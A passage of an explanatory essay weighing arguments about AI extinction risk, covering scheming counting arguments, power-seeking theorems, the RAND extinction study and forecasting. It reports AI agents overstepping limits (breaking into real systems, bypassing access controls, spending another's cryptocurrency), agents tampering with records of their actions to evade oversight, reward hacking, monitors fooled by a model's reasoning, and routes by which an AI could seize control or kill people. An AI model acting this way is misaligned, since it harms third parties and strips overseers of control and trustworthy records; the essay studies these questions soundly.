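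Employment figures are closer to what people care about, but harder to interpret. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The decline came mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. *AI 2027* describes something similar in late 2026, when AI takes some jobs, creates others and throws the market for junior programmers into turmoil.

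The report names AI as a possible cause, but the decline began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and hardly any company had reorganised its work around it. High interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom better explain the start of the decline. AI may well explain more of what came later. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the loss would be about 1 percent of American jobs, which is serious but far smaller than the upheaval the scenario describes for 2027 and 2028.

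In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR directly tested how AI affects skilled work. It recruited 16 programmers who knew their projects well and decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. Models at the time already did well on coding tests, so the result supports Narayanan's distinction between a capable model and a useful product. It is also a reason to distrust self-reports, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff describe.

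The result didn't hold in METR's second round, which began in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated that returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though neither estimate ruled out no effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This made the results unreliable, so METR decided to redesign the experiment. The participants' reluctance to work without AI also showed how fast a habit can spread among programmers, who don't need permission to change how they work.

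### A danger that starts inside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on their claim that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not while they develop it. This claim is plainly right about bad medical advice or lost jobs. The AI Futures Project replies that the adopters who matter most for its scenario are the AI companies, followed by governments and the military. An AI company has the most expert users in the world, little regulation and no need to wait for a customer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, which starts plotting while the public is still getting used to a weaker model.

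Using an AI inside a company is still deployment, and people can restrict and monitor it there as they can elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling an AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face hack counts against that, since OpenAI noticed it only after its agents had carried it out, and the slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms did not affect it.

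Slow diffusion could help less directly, if developers need the outside world to make AI much more capable. *Lab vs. Life: What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?*, an essay on the slow view, raises this possibility. An AI that had to learn management or medicine from years of real work would improve only as fast as employers and patients accepted it. AI seems likely to need such experience for many professions, but much less likely to need it for AI research, which mostly takes place on the laboratory's own computers. This need would therefore delay an AI that is superhuman at everything more than one that is superhuman at building AI.

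Slow adoption could also limit what a hostile AI can do. Even in the race ending of AI 2027, the AI waits until 2030 to kill people, more than two years after it becomes superintelligent, and by then it has robots and factories that can run without them. An AI that wants to keep operating needs someone to maintain its power stations and make its chips. If automating that work took twenty years, the AI would depend on people for that long. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to shorten the wait by designing better robots and persuading officials to cut red tape. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain converts car factories to build robots and plans to make a million a month by the middle of 2028. Nobody has tested whether good advice can speed up construction and supply chains that much, and the evidence from electrification is most relevant to extinction on this point.

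Slow diffusion also makes trouble inside a laboratory harder to see from outside. Counts of users and jobs would look ordinary even if research inside one company had become ten times faster. In the joint statement, both sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Anthropic and OpenAI may keep their strongest models for internal use. That would stop the models from spreading to the public but leave them at work inside the companies, which is where the danger begins in *AI 2027*.

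## Counting arguments: would advanced AI have goals that endanger people?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is dangerous because its goals differ from those OpenBrain intended. Many skeptics about extinction see no reason to expect this of a real system. Proponents usually begin their answer with two general claims about intelligence and goals.

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It would understand that people object to its plans, but this wouldn't make it care about their objections. If the thesis is right, even a very intelligent machine would not necessarily discover morality and act on it. But the thesis concerns only which goals are possible, so it gives no reason to think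 a bad goal is likely.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means help achieve very different final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. An AI that wants to cure cancer and an AI that wants to make paperclips will both do better if they keep running, keep their goals, and get more money and computing power. People who might switch them off are an obstacle to both. If the claim is right, an AI could endanger people without being hostile to them.

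### The wish to dominate

The simplest reply, from Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, is that people want to dominate others because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and nobody has to build that wish into a machine. LeCun cites orangutans, which are nearly as clever as chimpanzees but mostly solitary, and show little interest in ruling each other. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, was blunter in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He described a public fear that machines will come alive, realise that people exploit them and rise up, and called it "complete and absolute nonsense".

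He may well be right about that, but proponents make a different argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He thought only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.

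That is a better argument than the one about evolution. LeCun and Russell now disagree about whether developers can reliably give a machine limited goals and safeguards that hold, rather than about whether danger requires an inherited drive. Such goals and safeguards are hard to guarantee because many different goals might produce the same high score in training.

### More ways to deceive than to be honest

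The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the worst version of this problem in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers has four steps:

1. An honest AI scores well only if its goal is close to what its trainers reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be honest for now will serve nearly all of them.
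3. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest AIs among the systems that score well.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out to refute this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They began by using the same four steps to reach a conclusion known to be false.

Their parallel is overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network that has learned a real pattern must give particular answers to questions it has never seen, while one that has only memorised can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

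They worked through an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning a sum to every pair. The network trained on only 992 pairs. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, but nearly all of these get almost every other pair wrong. One picked at random would be right on about 5,000 of the 100 million remaining pairs, or 0.005 percent. But real networks trained on the problem do learn to add.

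Training finds networks that work on new examples even though networks that fail on them also exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were close to the ones that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training passed through a region full of them and still reached a network that scored 98.5 percent on new examples. Larger networks also usually do better than smaller ones, whereas the counting argument implies that they should do worse because they can represent more wrong answers.

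### Equal chances for what?

Belrose and Pope say the error is in the fourth step, which relies on the principle of indifference. This principle gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. It works for predicting which face a die will land on, because manufacturers make dice to be fair, but not for predicting the die's exact position, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. It can also make any event 50 percent likely if the two possibilities are that the event happens and that it doesn't.

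Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in geometry, shows the difficulty more exactly. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's end points are chosen at random, 1/2 if a point is chosen at random along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random within the circle. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses the puzzle to argue that calling an AI's goal "random" means nothing until someone describes the process that selects it.

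In the discussion below the post, its author applies the same point to biology. Very few possible DNA sequences would produce an animal with legs, yet legs are common because natural selection favours them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the AI argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have evolved. Training, like evolution, doesn't pick at random from all the possibilities.

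A defender of the count might reply that indifference is acceptable for goals, even if not for behaviour, because goals come first and cause behaviour. Belrose and Pope deny that goals come first. On their view, a network learns many habits that suit different situations, and people use the word "goal" to summarise the result. They add that a network with one all-purpose planner and a separate slot for its goal would be wasteful, since it would have to keep knowledge useful for goals it doesn't have. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

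### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rejected the overfitting parallel itself, replying that Belrose and Pope had counted input–output rules when they should have counted the networks or programs that carry them out. Suppose a network were a program exactly 1,000 bits long. A simple rule for addition might take 100 bits, leaving 900 that can have any value, so 2^900 different programs add correctly. A table of memorised answers might take 600 bits, leaving 400, so 2^400 programs memorise. Programs that learn the pattern then outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2^500, and counting no longer leads to the absurd prediction that networks will overfit.

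Hubinger's reply shows that counting can work as a method, but not that schemers would outnumber honest programs. That depends on how many bits it takes to specify each kind of program. If describing helpfulness takes 50 bits and the planning that deception requires takes 80, honest programs outnumber schemers by about a billion (2^30) to one. If the two numbers are swapped, schemers outnumber honest programs by the same ratio. Nobody has measured either number for a real network, and Hubinger granted that researchers don't understand real networks well enough to do the count properly.

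Steven Byrnes, who defended the 2008 picture of takeoff, tried to remove one of the two numbers. He agreed that deception takes planning and that most networks can't do it, but he argued that anyone discussing a superintelligence has already assumed it can plan, so a schemer needs no extra ability. That leaves only the goal to compare, and in his view an arbitrary goal is easier to specify than helpfulness. Byrnes conceded that a schemer would also have to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation and counts slightly against it, and that if schemers were unlikely for other reasons, the count would add almost nothing.

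Carlsmith had said he found a looser version of the argument more convincing. It holds only that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason to dismiss it. In answer to Belrose and Pope, he argued that the failure of counting arguments for overfitting does not show that they fail for scheming. He imagined a man named Bob who ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. If Bob went golfing last week in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, counting would have led to the wrong guess about his leisure, but that is little evidence about what he ate for dinner.

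The comparison with Bob makes the counting argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the same training process determines both whether a network overfits and whether it schemes. Carlsmith's stronger point is that engineers detect overfitting by testing a network on examples it hasn't seen, but a schemer would pass those tests because passing them serves its plan. Neural networks' success on new examples is therefore good evidence that they learn real patterns, but much weaker evidence about why they behave well.

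Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 percent goes well beyond what they showed. Refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is nearly impossible. They did offer a few direct reasons, including that scheming requires long chains of if-then reasoning, which they thought the structure of neural networks made difficult. That reason is less convincing now that leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

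One commenter on their essay brought up more modest evidence from a video game. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead. The AI had learned a wrong goal, as proponents fear, but it was a particular wrong goal that the training had failed to distinguish from the right one. Putting the coin somewhere else in a few percent of the training games was enough to fix this.

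Some proponents argue without counting goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, support their claim that AI will have alien preferences mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception, and birth rates in many rich countries are now far below replacement. This is one real case of a selection process producing minds that don't pursue what it selected for. It is weak evidence about AI, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model's behaviour and change its training.

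### Theorems about power

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to put instrumental convergence on firmer ground by proving it. Alex Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. In a simplified case, an AI can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among *n* others. If the value of each outcome comes independently from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of those *n* with probability:

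*n* / (*n* + 1)

If an AI can reach nine outcomes by staying on and only one by shutting down, staying on is the better choice for 90 percent of goals. None of these goals includes survival, so the theorem is a clear answer to the claim that an AI would need a drive for self-preservation to prefer staying on.

David Thorstad argues that such theorems prove much less than proponents need. The theorems describe how an ideal agent would act if its goals came from a suitable random distribution, but real systems are not ideal agents, and their goals come from training. So even if its proof is rigorous, the theorem has the same weakness as the argument about schemers. Turner himself later came to oppose using it to predict how trained systems will behave.

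Thorstad also objects to the theorems' use of the word "power", which roughly means having many options open. An AI that prefers more options might avoid being switched off or keep some money in reserve. It would have to want far more power than that to try to disempower all of humanity, and the theorems give no reason to expect it to want that much. A proponent can reply that for some goals more power is always better, but this is a claim about which goals an AI will have, and the theorems were supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

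### The misbehaviour of 2026

When Belrose and Pope wrote, both sides had little evidence beyond theory and small experiments, but by the end of 2026 they could argue about real incidents.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task.

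The models behaved very differently. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Stronger hints that they were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. In a recreated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

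Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight, which is important evidence that these particular models were not schemers. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But few of those transcripts can have involved a similar temptation, so the 30 percent figure is a better guide to what happens in such cases.

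OpenAI's record is longer, with 19 published cases counted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered the cases only months later. One model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, though the question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that wasn't its own after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

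The break-in at Hugging Face is the most troubling case for skeptics. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately, but the agents coordinated and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Attempts to hide evidence are closer to scheming than anything in Anthropic's four cases. But they don't show that the agents had a long-term goal, because an agent that cheats on a test has a reason to hide it even if it cares only about the test.

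These are only the cases that somebody noticed and published. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 catalogue that excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. Nobody can calculate from such a list how often AI agents misbehave.

### Ordinary security failures?

Zack Korman wrote *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) after Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare data portal in June. OpenAI told the government in September, in an email to a public inbox. Korman, a skeptic, argues that the danger is mundane and that the fear of extinction makes it worse. If people define superintelligence as something that can get past any security measure, then by definition security can't protect anyone from it. He says believers then put all their hopes in alignment and neglect the controls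 that would have stopped the actual incidents.

The record supports much of this. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. A company that takes months to notice a break-in has a security problem, whatever goals its software has. Both companies have since tightened their controls.

But poor security explains only how the models were able to do harm, not why one of them used a misconfigured connection against a stranger. Proponents think instrumental convergence explains that. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes models that use "early forms of instrumental convergence" to finish a task even when they have to get around their instructions. The description fits several cases well. The models tried to get access or money as a means to something else, usually a dull task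 that people had given them, with the kind of limited goal that was supposed to make LeCun's coffee robot safe.

The incidents also show that security and alignment are harder to separate than Korman suggests, because a misaligned model can unintentionally weaken a security measure. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins, the live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did so reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too.

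Yoshua Bengio's explanation of the OpenAI cases, which Forlini quotes, doesn't fully fit either side's theory. Bengio thinks that the programs that scored the agents in training sometimes failed to notice cheating and rewarded it, so the agents learned to cheat. If so, the agents learned what their training rewarded, much as Belrose and Pope would predict, rather than drawing a strange goal at random from a vast space of goals. But Belrose and Pope also wrote that deep learning favours networks that generalise "the way humans want". In these cases, training seems to have favoured behaviour that the scoring programs rewarded but humans didn't want.

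### Does good behaviour carry over?

If training determines an AI's goals, the remaining question is whether developers can train good goals that still hold in new situations. Anthropic has published evidence on both sides.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the unethical option.

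| Extra training | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3%, or 1% with more examples |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so it could make a model look safer than it was.

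Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour arose because safety training had covered conversations but not situations in which the AI acts on its own. In those situations, they think, the model relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem. This is a difficulty for the counting argument, because a goal copied from a familiar story is not arbitrary, and better stories would hardly help if it were. It is also a difficulty for the view that machines can't acquire a desire to survive unless evolution or an engineer gives them one, since a model could learn it from the many characters in human writing who want to survive.

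Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since a few methods can generalize well while most don't. But Lindsey's judgment deserves more weight as a guide to the next model, because he was describing Anthropic's experience more broadly, while Kutasov and colleagues mostly measured one family of fictional dilemmas in older models.

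Poor generalisation makes the third premise of the extinction argument, that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones, more plausible than Belrose and Pope allowed, but it doesn't make the difference as large as the counting argument implies. A model that is honest in most situations and reckless in some is misaligned, but far less so than one that has only ever pretended to share its developers' goals. Developers can't test a model in the situation that matters most, in which it could really take control and nobody could stop it. They have to rely on behaviour it learned in other situations, and evidence from 2026 gives them good reasons to doubt that this behaviour will carry over.

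## The RAND study: could an AI kill everyone?

Even if training does give an AI goals for which it would kill people, it would have to kill more than eight billion of them, spread over every continent and thousands of islands, to cause extinction. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could do that.

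Michael Vermeer, the study's first author, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started out skeptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

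### Three routes and four requirements

The team examined three dangers that people commonly call existential, and worked out how an AI might exploit each.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads | Too few weapons to reach everyone or to ruin all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
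| Deliberate climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to evade international monitoring of a huge industrial effort |

Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people might not cause extinction. It would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.3 billion people, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million. The team saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction because many of the last survivors would be people the disease had never reached.

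Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally.

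RAND's conclusions are therefore less reassuring than their reputation suggests. The team came close to ruling out extinction by nuclear war, though Vermeer says only "probably". They did not rule out extinction by disease or climate change, and gave no probability for either. That result is hard to square with their opening hypothesis, unless "conclusively" means meeting a standard that no description of a future event could meet.

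Vermeer nevertheless argues against halting AI development, which he says makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. That doesn't follow from the study. Someone who values the benefits highly might still accept a delay if the risk were large enough, and the study didn't measure the risk. His other recommendations are easier to accept because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would protect people whether the threat came from an AI, a government or an accident.

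### What human resilience protects against

The argument from human resilience isn't specific to AI. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?* points out that humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal and live in deserts, tundra and rainforest. A species spread so widely can lose one habitat and survive in another. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, finds that every suggested cause would require events that have been very rare or have never happened, though it doesn't rule extinction out.

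Most of this evidence comes from disasters such as asteroid impacts. A hostile AI could hunt down survivors, so a better comparison may be what people have done to other species. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. People would be much harder to wipe out, because the pigeons lived on a single continent and bred in enormous flocks. Still, the pigeons' large population didn't protect them from hunters who had guns and railways.

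RAND's first requirement has a gap, because an AI could cause extinction without aiming at it, as people did with the pigeons. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known proponents of the extinction argument, don't expect an AI to aim at extinction. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, one of the explicit premises of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a superintelligent AI will almost surely want something that destroys humanity "as a side effect". None of RAND's three routes covers MIRI's example, an Earth made uninhabitable by the waste and heat of machine industry. An AI that took this course wouldn't need to aim at extinction, and if it were already strong enough to ignore opposition, it wouldn't need to hide. It would still need control of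 physical industry and a way to run it without people.

### Extinction by 2030

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Coxon left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though some people suspected a marketing stunt. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon warns of systems that will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

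Coxon then gave a television interview to Anderson Cooper, and Gary Marcus replied with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus trusts Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think and defends him against attacks on his character, but he doesn't think that training language models qualifies anyone to predict how a war between people and machines would go. Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, and says most insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. This criticism is fair when applied to insiders' views on the last two premises of the extinction argument, which concern power and killing. It is much weaker when applied to their views on how capable AI will become or whether its training works, because they study those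 questions for a living.

Marcus says nobody needs to worry about human extinction by 2030. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over the world now or will be soon, and he says they aren't superintelligent yet, although he presumes they will be eventually. He argues that even a superintelligence with a motive would still have to carry out the "complete annihilation of the human species", and he has never seen a proponent explain well how it would do so. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt, but finds its account of the killing weak.

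Marcus also thinks that AI is already doing harm, that the leading companies are guilty of hubris, and that their growing power is itself highly dangerous. In October he warned on television that AI will cost human lives and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. His advice on the Yudkowsky–Soares book, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, had been "Don’t panic. Don’t dismiss." He also blames a decade of extinction warnings for making the AI companies richer, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of this.

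RAND's four requirements support Marcus's case against extinction by 2030. Even in *AI 2027*, the AI still needs people for more than two years after it becomes superintelligent. Adjusted for its record, the scenario puts superintelligence in the spring of 2029, so the same wait would last until 2031 or later. Extinction by 2030 would therefore require events to move faster than in the adjusted version of the best-known fast scenario. But an error of a year or two in Coxon's date would be little comfort, and Marcus's case against that date applies much less to 2040. RAND also did roughly what Marcus says proponents have failed to do. It worked through the killing step by step, and it did not rule out two of the three routes it studied.

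### Methods that nobody has foreseen

A month after RAND published its study, a Dutch nonprofit responded with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025). The nonprofit first objects that Vermeer's team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves, and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already know about.

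This objection has some force. A similar panel in 1900 could hardly have listed nuclear war or engineered disease, which are two of RAND's three routes. AI has also begun to surprise experts, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face.

But no study could count against the objection as it stands, because even if researchers ruled out every route they examined, a proponent could still suggest another. One reader of the Observatory's post asked for a concrete example and argued that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools.

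The objection is easier to assess as a claim about how good people are at finding such methods. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an easy way to kill everyone exists, and then a thorough search finds nothing. Her estimate should fall to about 9 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of finding any method that existed, but only to about 44 percent if it had a 20 percent chance. Proponents of the objection are in effect saying that the search's chance was closer to 20 percent. Nobody has measured that chance for human extinction, but researchers could measure it on harmless problems. They could ask experts to list every way to defeat a simulated defence, then see how often a more capable AI found one they had missed.

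The objection also has less force against RAND's requirements than against its list of routes. An unknown weapon would still need materials, energy and some means of reaching people. The atomic bomb surprised nearly everyone, yet building it took more than 100,000 workers and several large industrial sites. Even if governments can't guess what an AI would do next, they can watch for signs that it is gaining control of factories or becoming able to maintain its own power supply. A method that needed almost no industry would escape this monitoring, so anyone whose argument relies on one should at least explain why physics would allow it.

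### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory's second objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction afterwards, by any method and over any length of time. It might also hire or persuade people to do the work that RAND thought would require capable robots.

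The example makes conquest look easier than it was. A German army had already invaded, the Dutch government continued the war from London, and most people who surrendered expected to live. People who knew that surrender meant death would have had far less reason to give up. An AI could conceal its intentions, but it would then need to be good at deception as well as force.

Control would nevertheless remove much of the protection that resilience offers. Survivors on a remote island can rebuild if their enemy has collapsed too, but not if it still runs the planet and has centuries to find them. Nor would it have to hunt them, since it could simply take what they live on. A standard model from ecology describes how one population shrinks as another uses up shared resources:

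d*H*/d*t* = *rH*(1 − (*H* + *cR*)/*K*)

Here *H* is the number of people, *r* is their growth rate when resources are plentiful, and *K* is the number of people all the resources could support. *R* is the size of the machine economy, and *c* is how many people each unit of it displaces. If machines use half the resources, the human population settles at half of *K*, even if nothing targets people. It falls to zero only if machines use all the resources.

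Resilience therefore still matters. If *K* is 10 billion and 5,000 people are enough to keep the species going, machines would have to take all but one part in two million of what people need. Competition for land and energy seems unlikely to go that far by itself, but a change to something everyone shares, such as the air or the temperature, could, as in MIRI's overheated Earth scenario. The model also treats people as passive, although they own nearly all the resources today and can object to losing them. Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since worked on a related approach. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecological models, which could be more useful than a list of weapons for noticing a gradual loss.

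An AI in control might also leave people something. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could expand into space would give up very little by sparing the Earth. An AI that cared even slightly about people would have enough reason to do so, but a completely indifferent one would not. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter considers the view that AIs would compromise with people because both sides usually lose more by fighting than by settling. The commenter still finds it plausible that a single, powerful AI with no concern for people would seize control, but thinks the outcome is hard to predict if there are several AIs or if they care a little about people. Bargaining protects people only while they have something to offer or can do some damage.

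This second objection changes the claim proponents have to defend. The outcome is still extinction, but a sudden attack no longer follows, nor does Coxon's "by the end of the decade." Proponents have to show that an AI could take control, which is easier than showing that it could kill everyone at once, but they also need a reason to think it would use that control to leave people with nothing.

### Would losing control be nearly as bad?

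Some proponents would say the last step hardly matters, because a permanent loss of control would be almost as bad as extinction. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, grouped the two together when he backed Coxon's warning. Axios quotes him saying that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether extinction would follow.

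Whether permanent disempowerment would be about as bad as extinction depends on one's values and on what the loss of control would be like. Machines could govern a prosperous population that can no longer vote them out, or they could keep a few thousand people alive in captivity. Someone who cares most about what humanity could achieve over millions of years may think either would waste nearly all of that potential. A parent who wants her children to grow up would think the first far better than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues' definition of survival partly supports the parent's view, since it allows for AI systems that hold political control.

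RAND's study barely addresses this broader danger because its authors deliberately limited their question to extinction. A commenter made this point under the Observatory's post and accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts. That is a fair defence of the study, but a politician would still be wrong to read the study as evidence that AI can't take over, because an AI could govern people even if it couldn't kill them all.

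The danger that AI could take control of humanity does not show that it would kill everyone. Someone who predicts extinction and then argues that survivors might live under machine rule has given up the prediction. Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky–Soares book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open. Whether it would succeed depends less on how many people a weapon could reach than on how much control of the economy and the armed forces people give to AI, and whether they could take it back.

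## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what forecasters and researchers expect

RAND's team said which routes to extinction they couldn't rule out, but didn't estimate how likely any of them was. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, had already collected such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change each other's minds. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting contests. The other 80 were experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of them on AI.

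### How the tournament worked

Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, read each other's reasons and revised their numbers over four stages. The institute gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

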